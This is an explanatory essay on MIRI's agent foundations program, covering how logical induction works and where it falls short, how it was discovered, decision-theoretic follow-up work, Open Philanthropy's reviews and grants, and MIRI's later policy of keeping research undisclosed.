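The traders see the prices before they trade, but the algorithm has to choose those prices based on how the traders will respond, so there could be no prices that work. This problem could arise with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the share pays $1 and everyone should buy it. If the price is 50 cents or more, the share pays nothing and everyone should sell it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. But traders must respond continuously to prices, so a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between.

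The algorithm works in four steps.

1. It lists the traders. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops each program when its time runs out. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n the algorithm uses the first n.
2. It caps their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy that can never lose more than b dollars. The copy trades exactly like the original unless a trade could break the budget, in which case it trades less.
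3. It pools their trades. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the whole pool can never lose more than $2, although it contains infinitely many copies.
4. It finds prices at which the pool cannot profit. Imagine a rule that raises the price of whatever the pool would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the pool buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain whatever turns out to be true.

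A computer can't always find these prices exactly, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices that limit the pool's possible gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars. The pool therefore gains less than $1 in total.

Suppose some trader could exploit this market. One of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade exactly as the original does, and would make unlimited gains. That copy's weight in the pool is small but fixed, so the pool would make unlimited gains too, since all the other copies together lose at most $2. But the pool gains less than $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

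### An example: far-off digits of pi

Let the nth sentence be "the 10ⁿth decimal digit of pi is a 7". A program can write this sentence quickly, but as n increases, the time needed to calculate the digit soon becomes enormous. Assume that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no fast strategy can pick out digits that are more or less likely than average to be 7s.

Suppose the market always prices the nth sentence at 30 cents on day n. A trader sells one share for 30 cents, waits until the deductive process has settled that digit, and then sells a share of that day's sentence. It pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains about 20 cents a share on average. Waiting keeps it from accumulating unsettled shares that could all go against it. Its losses are therefore bounded while its gains grow without limit, which means that it exploits the market.

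If the price were always 5 cents, a similar trader could profit by buying. A market that no trader can exploit must therefore bring its price for the nth sentence on day n closer and closer to 10 cents. Much later, when the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $1 or zero.

The algorithm arrives at 10% because any other figure would let some trader make money. Neither that figure nor the assumption that digits of pi look random is built into it. If the digits did contain a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader using that program would force the prices to reflect it.

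### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the other proofs also describe a trader that would get rich if the market lacked the desired property. For instance, the probability of every sentence converges, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The final probabilities are also coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of logic and probability. Theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and if one sentence implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Earlier algorithms could already do this, but a method can meet that requirement while giving a sentence an arbitrary probability until someone proves it.

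Logical inductors also learn patterns in theorems before proofs are found, which is a much stronger property. If a program can quickly write down a list of theorems, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs get longer at an enormous rate. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was often right without giving proofs. After enough of the claims had held up, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones he could not yet verify.

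The same holds for relationships between sentences. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but nobody can prove this in general. A logical inductor learns to make its probabilities for the three possible outputs on the nth input add up to about 1, long before anyone could run the program on that input.

Its probabilities are also calibrated. Among the sentences to which it gives about 80%, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this proportion settles down. A proportion may never settle if, for example, the sentences come in groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a group are true or all are false. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but the proportion that have turned out true will be far from 50% after almost every group.

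A logical inductor never becomes permanently certain of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. If the price of such a sentence sank toward zero, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on shares when the price fell below 50 cents, then 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still pay $1.

The results on self-reference matter most to the rest of the agenda. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and it learns to assign them accurately. If a sentence amounts to "the probability of this sentence on day n is below 80%", its probability on day n approaches 80% as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below 80%.

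A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 95%, its current probability for that sentence is at least 95%. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for a system that relies on proofs. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors uses a slightly blurred threshold instead of an exact one, which allows exceptions for paradoxical sentences. But the result covers only beliefs, and an agent deciding whether to build a successor must also judge what the successor will do.

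### Where it falls short

The algorithm is far too slow to use. To check one candidate set of prices, it must calculate the pool's gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded, and each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations. It may need to check a vast number of candidates every day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the method as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

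The criterion also gives no useful guarantee of how soon an inductor will learn anything. One of the theorems shows that a logical inductor would still be one if all its probabilities were set to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. The criterion therefore puts no limit on how bad the probabilities can be over a finite period, however long, and showing how fast a particular algorithm learns requires a separate analysis.

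*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, points out that logical induction sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do. It also doesn't estimate how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task. Logical induction therefore can't be used to predict what a real AI system will be able to work out next year. A theory that provided both limits and estimates could make some machine learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results.

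One of the unmet requirements is that a reasoner become certain of a true general law, such as "every number has this property", once it has checked every example. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had already proved in 2013 that no computable method can meet this requirement together with some of the others.

Logical induction's lack of any account of decisions is more serious for a theory of agents. In 2017 Garrabrant showed how an obvious design for an agent can fail even when the choice is between taking $5 and taking $10. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate how much money each action would bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

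Suppose one trader has most of the money in the market and bets that if the agent took the $10, it would get nothing. The agent consults the prices and takes the $5. The bet is then void, because the agent didn't take the $10, and the trader loses nothing. The trader can make the same bet the next day, and the agent may go on taking $5 forever. Betting corrects mistaken beliefs only when someone settles the bets, and nobody can settle a bet about an action the agent never takes.

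One could make the agent occasionally try each action at random. But a random action could be disastrous, and the agent also learns the wrong thing from these trials when others are predicting it. Suppose the agent gets a large bonus if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't foresee the random trials, so the agent's choice in those trials doesn't affect the bonus. The agent learns that taking the $10 always brings a little more, so it keeps taking the $10 and loses the bonus.

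Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance. A poker player does something similar by betting in a way that reveals little about any hand, even when this costs money on the current hand. An ordinary Bayesian agent can go back to its original probabilities to work out such a policy, but a logical inductor learns by calculating, and nobody knew how to make it choose as though it had not yet done the calculation. Logical induction largely solved one of the agenda's six problems, at least as a definition of the ideal, but left the problem of logical counterfactuals open.

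### How Garrabrant and his colleagues found it

According to Garrabrant, the work began in 2013, when he was in Los Angeles and had no connection with MIRI. He wanted to know how an agent should combine its probabilities for two statements that turn out to be logically equivalent. In December he described an idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a clever person at the local LessWrong meetup. Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem, and already had a better proposal. In April 2014 they started the first of the local research groups that MIRI called MIRIx.

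They soon abandoned Garrabrant's original idea because, under it, learning that A implies B could make B much less probable. In August 2014 they visited MIRI, where they discussed giving a far-off digit of pi a probability of one in ten. Garrabrant then proposed a concrete goal, the Benford test. It is named after Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers about 30% begin with a 1. An algorithm passes if it learns to give the right probability to sentences whose truth looks random to any fast program, such as "this enormous number begins with a 1".

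For about six months, the group found no algorithm that passed the Benford test. In March 2015 Garrabrant found one, but he considered it ugly. He became a MIRI contractor to write it up, and then noticed that its probability for a single sentence might never settle down. The probabilities from Demski's method did settle on a coherent limit, but the method did not pass the Benford test. Garrabrant set out to find one method that could do both.

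Two papers from April 2016 each record one half of this work. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) deals with logical relationships. For example, if a fast program lists groups of three sentences, exactly one of which is true, the three probabilities must come to add up to 1 before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant defined this property in July 2015, and a couple of months later Benja Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method had it.

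*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) dealt with statistical patterns. It shows how standard learning methods, which compare forecasters by their total error, go wrong when results take longer and longer to arrive. Suppose forecasters must predict one coin flip once, the next flip ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on, and see each result only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%. But a forecaster who always predicts heads makes up all earlier losses whenever the latest coin lands heads, because that coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far.

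They solved this by comparing two forecasters only on predictions made after the previous prediction's result was known. Logical induction has a similar safeguard. It values a trader's unsettled bets at their worst as well as their best, so a trader can't gain an advantage by placing a huge number of bets on a single coin.

Garrabrant worked out how to unite the two halves in February 2016, while walking to work. He realized that passing the Benford test and having a coherent limit were both special cases of a single condition, that no gambler who starts with limited money and can see the prices should be able to win without limit. Jessica Taylor pointed out that they could require the gamblers' bets to vary continuously with the prices, as the group had done with reflective oracles. She and Garrabrant proved that same day that a market exists in which no such gambler can win without limit.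 The two forerunner papers appeared in April, two months after the main idea of their replacement.

The group spent the next six months tidying the theory. The algorithm hardly needed improving, since the first version already had nearly all the properties in the final paper. For much of that time, they were unsure whether to publish.

The discovery came a little over two and a half years after Garrabrant's first attempts, and seven people wrote at least one of the three papers. But Garrabrant did not work for MIRI full time until December 2015, two months before the main step, so the total effort was small. The group ran no experiments, but they could check any proposed algorithm against the Benford test or a coherent limit, and most of the proposals failed. They had no comparable test for decision theory, because people disagreed about the right answer in cases like the bomb.

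This history gives some support to the view that ability was the limiting factor, because one person had the central idea and a colleague supplied the missing piece within a day. It also shows how much they relied on other people's work. Taylor's suggestion came from an earlier MIRI result. The computer scientists Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used betting markets to build a learning algorithm in 2012, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of that idea. The work might also have taken much longer if Garrabrant had not met Demski by chance.

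### From beliefs to choices

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented a shorter version of the theory at an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), published by the same conference, tried to do for decisions what logical induction had done for beliefs. It described an agent that faces one decision after another and sees only the reward for the option it takes.

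Their theory replaces traders with hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward, and the agent chooses an option and estimates its own reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what it promised.

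To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each one also receives a small allowance, which adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so even a hypothesis with a bad record eventually gets another chance. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the same amount would not be enough.

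Suppose that in each round the agent can choose between a fixed payment and a payment equal to a far-off binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to choose the fixed payment when that is more than one half and the digit when it is less.

It also avoids the trap of the $5 and the $10. If an agent had settled on taking the $5, a hypothesis that recommended the $10 and promised a reward of $10 would outbid it. The agent would then have to try the $10, and would receive the promised reward every time. The theory can do this because it tests a hypothesis only by whether the agent gets the promised reward when it follows the recommendation, so it doesn't need to determine what an untaken action would have brought.

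In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take only the opaque box. Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. They won't necessarily cooperate, because the theorem shows that they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. Many games have a wide range of such patterns, and the theory doesn't predict which one will occur.

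Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether their conditions could be strengthened to give the agent coherent beliefs like those of a logical inductor. Their agent considers only its immediate reward, so it can't plan. Like a logical inductor, it is guaranteed to behave well only in the limit, so an agent that has to get its first important decision right would need a different kind of guarantee.

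## How did outside reviewers judge the results?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had to decide how much to give MIRI. Few people outside the institute were clearly qualified to judge whether its theorems were impressive or would help with alignment, so Open Philanthropy organized an extensive review.

### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. They were logical induction, its two forerunners (*Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*), an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on approximation algorithms, and a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented model polymorphism in the proof-checking program HOL.

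Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

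The advisors concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research they might fund. They were less sure of the second conclusion, and some thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if someone pursued it effectively. But they strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems.

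Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as the main exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisors thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive, so the comparison doesn't show how much a lack of talent, rather than a lack of guidance, limited MIRI's researchers.

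Open Philanthropy recommended a single grant of $500,000 to MIRI, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have paid for four to six more researchers. Many of its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about alignment since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and it drew technical people into the field. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the large amount of time they had spent on the review.

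Open Philanthropy also doubted its own judgment. Christiano had thought about these questions longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Perhaps he understood it better, but he had also collaborated with MIRI's researchers, so he may have shared their taste in problems.

### How hard were the theorems?

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviewers' detailed comments on three of the papers. The form for outside reviewers included a question about how long someone else would need to derive similar results.

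The outside reviewer of the HOL paper guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, because it required rare skill in both mathematical logic and programming. One of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual program that updates itself.

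*Asymptotic Convergence* did much worse. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, because the published one had gaps. At one point, for example, it applied a bound that holds only for a fixed threshold to a random one. This reviewer also thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when studying reasoners that don't have enough of it.

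The reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* mostly accepted the mathematics but questioned its usefulness. The paper's algorithm gives a statement a series of probabilities that eventually settle down. Someone who has to act after a short calculation would want to know how close the current probability is to the final one, but one reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine this in general. The same reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and described their authors as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities".

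These estimates all assume that someone has already posed the question. The form suggested answers beginning "If working on these questions, a graduate student in my department could". Soares later said in an online discussion that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive part was that Garrabrant had identified two separate standards for reasoning about mathematics and noticed how hard they were to combine. In a separate online exchange, another commenter made a similar point, saying that anyone who told a bright graduate student to work on AI safety and came back a few years later to find papers like MIRI's would be delighted.

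The history of logical induction supports Soares here. Garrabrant found the method by trying to unite the two halves, and nobody could have predicted that by estimating how long either proof would take. But a researcher deserves credit for choosing a question only if the answer turns out to matter, so the reviewers still had to judge relevance.

### What the sample left out

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned self-reference. The review therefore covered nothing on decision theory, corrigibility or value learning.

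Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. It also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest over older work that Christiano might have helped with. The sample did not include the papers on FairBot and reflective oracles, both of which he had co-written. These choices suited a funder deciding whether to pay for more researchers, but they make the sample a doubtful guide to the best work the institute could do.

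The preference for newer staff did less harm than it might seem, because the reviewers still read work by the program's most successful theorist. Garrabrant was one of the newer staff and the lead author of both forerunner papers. The timing of the reviews was a bigger problem, because logical induction was still unpublished and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it after an in-person presentation, but no outside reviewer saw it.

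### MIRI's forecasts and reply

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016) published his forecasts and replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. He expected most outside reviewers to find the papers competent but to wonder whether the mathematics was hard and what problem it was meant to solve.

| Paper | Soares's probability that outside reviewers would call it "good" | What the reviewers thought |
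|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 10% | Impressive work that few people could do |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Apparently correct, but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | Easy to derive, with gaps in the proof |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | Very mixed |

MIRI also said in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If so, lukewarm reviews were weak evidence of failure. This explanation is more credible than one offered after the reviews, and the forecasts were roughly right.

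Soares's predictions were wrong in two places. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but he conceded that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. He had also underestimated how well the HOL paper would do. It was the paper closest to an established specialty, and Soares said MIRI had submitted it mainly for the contributions of Kumar, a major contributor to HOL. So at least one outsider who knew the field could recognize good work from MIRI without a long conversation.

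One reviewer asked why *Asymptotic Convergence* did not simply use a standard algorithm that gives more weight to forecasters with smaller total errors. Soares also pointed out that the paper's coin-flip example already shows that algorithm failing. But he agreed with the broader verdict that neither forerunner paper was compelling on its own.

Yudkowsky rejected difficulty as a measure. In an email written before the reviews, he predicted that the techniques people eventually use in safe AI systems will have cores simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around" in that area. He cited Judea Pearl's causal models, whose basic concept is much simpler than the theorems Pearl later proved about it.

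Good ideas often look obvious afterward, as do trivial ones, so a reviewer reading a new paper can't use Yudkowsky's standard to tell them apart. People can do so only later, by seeing whether anyone uses the idea.

### Dewey on whether the theory would apply

The 2016 report gave only its conclusions about relevance. In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an essay explaining his own reasoning about "highly reliable agent design". This is MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors.

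He began with the most convincing case for it he could make. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once it is powerful enough. Developers who design a system without a satisfying account of how it should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic. They should therefore work out that account first.

Dewey agreed that existing theories were inadequate and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would describe the systems people actually built. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, an idealized agent based on Solomonoff's predictor. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but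 he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than what MIRI was promising.

He gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research. He lowered his estimate to about 10% when he allowed for other research. He was most hopeful about an approach Christiano had proposed, which was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted to fund some of MIRI's work at a 10% chance, because few others would. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for it.

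Dewey counted the shortage of enthusiasts among AI researchers as evidence against the theory, but he considered whether it might only reflect MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia. He thought something similar had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's decision theory had won few supporters even though a few philosophers who had examined it closely convinced him that it was a significant advance. He was less willing to accept this explanation for the rest of the theory, because AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, and the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers' aims accurately even when they disliked them.

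Soares replied that a basic design choice can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws. When Dewey asked which failures MIRI's research would prevent, Soares answered that open problems and failures usually didn't match one to one. He expected a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, to help developers deal with many dangers at once, including deception.

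The relevance of this work is very hard to review because nobody can check a list of failures that the theory would prevent. Reviewers have to guess what future AI will be like and how much general understanding will help its builders. In his reply to the 2016 reviews, Soares traced most of the dispute to two such guesses. Compared with the advisors, he was more pessimistic about aligning systems whose reasoning nobody understands in a principled way, and he thought it easier for basic research to change which kind of AI people build first.

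A commenter in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, quoted an argument for funding MIRI that doesn't depend on these guesses. The argument was that if nobody knows which assumptions about future AI are right, funders should support groups with different assumptions, and no other group shared MIRI's. This is a good reason to keep a small program going, but it applies equally to a program that has proved very little.

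Part of the dispute came from confusion about what the theory was for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four different arguments for it:

- **Incidental utility:** The research teaches people something useful about AI safety, whether or not it matters more than other work.
- **Deconfusion:** People have to become less confused about agency before they can align AI, even if they never get an exact theory.
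- **Precise specification:** An exact theory would let people build at least one advanced system that they understand well.
- **Prediction:** An exact theory would let people predict roughly what any advanced system will do, however its makers built it.

One of the 2016 advisors objected that real AI systems would use rules of thumb and would not reason mainly by proving theorems. This is a strong objection to the argument from prediction, but a much weaker one to the argument from deconfusion, which Soares and others at MIRI usually made. Still, people who argue from deconfusion should give reviewers a way to tell whether a paper has made anyone less confused. Neither the difficulty of a proof nor a forecast about deep learning can show this.

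### The larger grants

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support for MIRI sooner than expected, recommending $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

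After weighing its advisors' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still skeptical that the research was valuable, but it was more convinced that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert is weak evidence, but this expert had judged the program's best result, which the outside reviewers of 2016 never saw.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's funds. It made two further grants:

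- **2019:** Open Philanthropy recommended $2,652,500 over two years.
- **2020:** Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, also over two years. With money still due from the 2019 grant, this came to roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021, as MIRI (2020) calculated. About $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

Open Philanthropy said of both grants that it saw the pros and cons much as before, so these increases are not evidence that reviewers had come to admire the research. A committee of staff and outside advisors set the amounts by averaging its members' votes on how to divide a budget among several organizations. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy admits that it was not vetting these organizations as thoroughly as it wanted to, and that donors sometimes believed its investigations went deeper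 than they did. By then MIRI was also keeping most of its new results internal.

### The record in journals and conferences

Academic referees provide a separate check. MIRI did not aim mainly at academic publication, and Soares thought its problems were often an awkward fit for universities. But its researchers did get a number of papers accepted:

- The HOL paper appeared at a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving, and *Reflective Oracles* at a 2015 workshop on logic and rationality.
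- The solution to the game theory problem about players' beliefs, which Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein based on reflective oracles, appeared at the 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue in the field.
- An early paper on the Benford test appeared at a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence. MIRI also lists a paper on value learning at a 2016 workshop on AI ethics.

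Soares had told Open Philanthropy that the game theory paper would impress reviewers more than the HOL paper or Kosoy's draft, and he put its chance of a "good" verdict above 40%. Open Philanthropy left the paper out of the review, which is another sign that the sample understated the program's technical quality.

The program's work on decision theory was its greatest success with academic philosophers. In "Cheating Death in Damascus", Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defended functional decision theory with an old puzzle. A man learns that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow, Damascus or Aleppo, and will come for him there. Whenever he leans toward one city, the other is safer according to causal decision theory, so he can never settle on a choice. They presented the paper at a workshop in 2017, and by late 2019 *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's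 most respected journals, had accepted it.

The journal's acceptance of the paper shows that specialists thought the argument deserved a place in the debate, but not that they agreed with the theory, which has serious critics. The referees also had no reason to ask whether the theory would help anyone align an AI system. The agenda as a whole didn't fit within any one academic discipline, and as late as 2022 Rice and Manheim wrote that none of the disciplines it touches had fully evaluated the work.

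## What happened to the undisclosed research of 2017 to 2020?

Outsiders have had little except progress reports from the people in charge by which to judge the projects MIRI began in 2017, whereas the reviewers of 2016 had papers to read. MIRI (2020) reported that these projects had been its largest focus of the past few years and that the main one had largely failed.

### What MIRI tried to build

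Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent. They measure a system's error on a task, calculate how a small change to each of its internal numbers would affect that error, adjust the numbers to reduce it, and repeat. The method works for many kinds of tasks, but nobody can read the resulting numbers as a line of reasoning.

MIRI wanted another way to produce capable systems. In his 2018 strategy update, Nate Soares wrote that the researchers were looking for new foundations for optimization that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. The foundations had to apply as broadly as gradient descent but didn't need to be as fast or efficient. The researchers also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made very transparent without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. They planned to experiment with alignment problems deeper than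 any that anyone had yet studied in software.

The ideas came from Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had started a forerunner of the work around 2015, when nobody knew whether the intuitions behind it would hold up.

The staff built software to test their intuitions and wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. Every expression has a type, such as "number" or "list of words", and before a program runs, a checker rejects it if its parts don't fit together. Soares promised applicants clear feedback, because a program either passes the type checker or fails, and a claim either has a proof or lacks one. Decision theorists get less feedback than this. But a type checker or a proof only shows that a construction is consistent with its own rules, so a theory can pass both tests without describing how a powerful AI would behave.

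Soares conceded that the new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. In the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a post linking to the update, readers discussed what the methods might look like. Charlie Steiner pointed out that any program able to recognize a cat has to be very complicated, whatever method produces it. Steiner suggested that it might be built from reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. The suggestion was a guess, since Soares had given no technical details.

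John Maxwell, another commenter, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, as gradient descent does, and changing the world to suit one's preferences, as an agent does. The algorithms for these are often quite different. Soares presented the new foundations as an alternative to gradient descent, but the systems he feared were agents, so a good answer to Maxwell would have had to explain how progress on one kind of optimization would help with the other.

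### Hiring engineers

The new work also changed the kind of staff MIRI could use. MIRI (2017) announced its first engineering hires that December, one from Google and one from a search startup. It aimed to add about ten research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. In a footnote, MIRI warned donors that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work".

By the following year, Soares wanted people as able as a very good Google programmer, but he didn't require a doctorate or research experience. He also relaxed the requirement that recruits share MIRI's taste in problems, because he thought the new work gave clearer signs of what to do next. So MIRI's leaders believed they had found a kind of alignment research that would go faster with more people, and if they were right, the expansion should have shown it.

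### The case for secrecy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction so far to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences.

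MIRI adopted the policy partly because a better understanding of alignment might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why he couldn't rule this out.

The first was interval arithmetic. Computers round off numbers, so a long calculation can drift away from the right answer. A program that uses interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number, so the user knows the true answer lies between them. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible.

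His other example was probability theory, which can't identify a cat in a picture but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Discoveries like that could speed up AI in ways nobody had foreseen. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery one had made, so he favored delaying disclosure, perhaps for a very long time. He acknowledged the danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. But his colleagues disagreed about how close it was.

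He also argued that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid an idea until they had considered where it might lead, which they usually hadn't done. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that sharing an idea outside would require a long approval process. The researchers reported thinking more freely there and taking their brainstorming further. David Manheim recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. But the evidence for the benefit is thin, because it consists of the researchers' own impressions, and a retreat might feel productive for other reasons.

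The remaining reasons concerned time and attention. Writing for outsiders is slow, and Soares doubted that half-formed ideas would be much use to them. He compared the policy to the "stealth mode" some startup founders work in before revealing a product, and noted that people doing early work in a science have often been solitary or geographically isolated.

Ben Pace, a commenter who found this persuasive, quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked in isolation from 1945 to 1948 and believed this had taught him to rely on his own judgment. Grothendieck recalled meeting many mathematicians more brilliant than himself who did beautiful work but changed little, because they never left the framework they had been given. His example supports a few years of solitude better than secrecy by default, since he later published a great deal that other mathematicians could check and use.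 Pace thought the policy made sense for research progress but was a very bad strategy for building a field.

### What it cost

Soares set out the costs himself and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose insights that could have sped up their own work.
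- Visitors and outside researchers could give less feedback on work they hadn't seen.
- Donors would have less to go on when deciding whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and strain relationships.

MIRI planned to make up for some of the recruiting losses, partly through workshops for programmers. Soares wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. Those drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, when it relied more on outreach and had less money. He still expected the policy to speed up the research overall.

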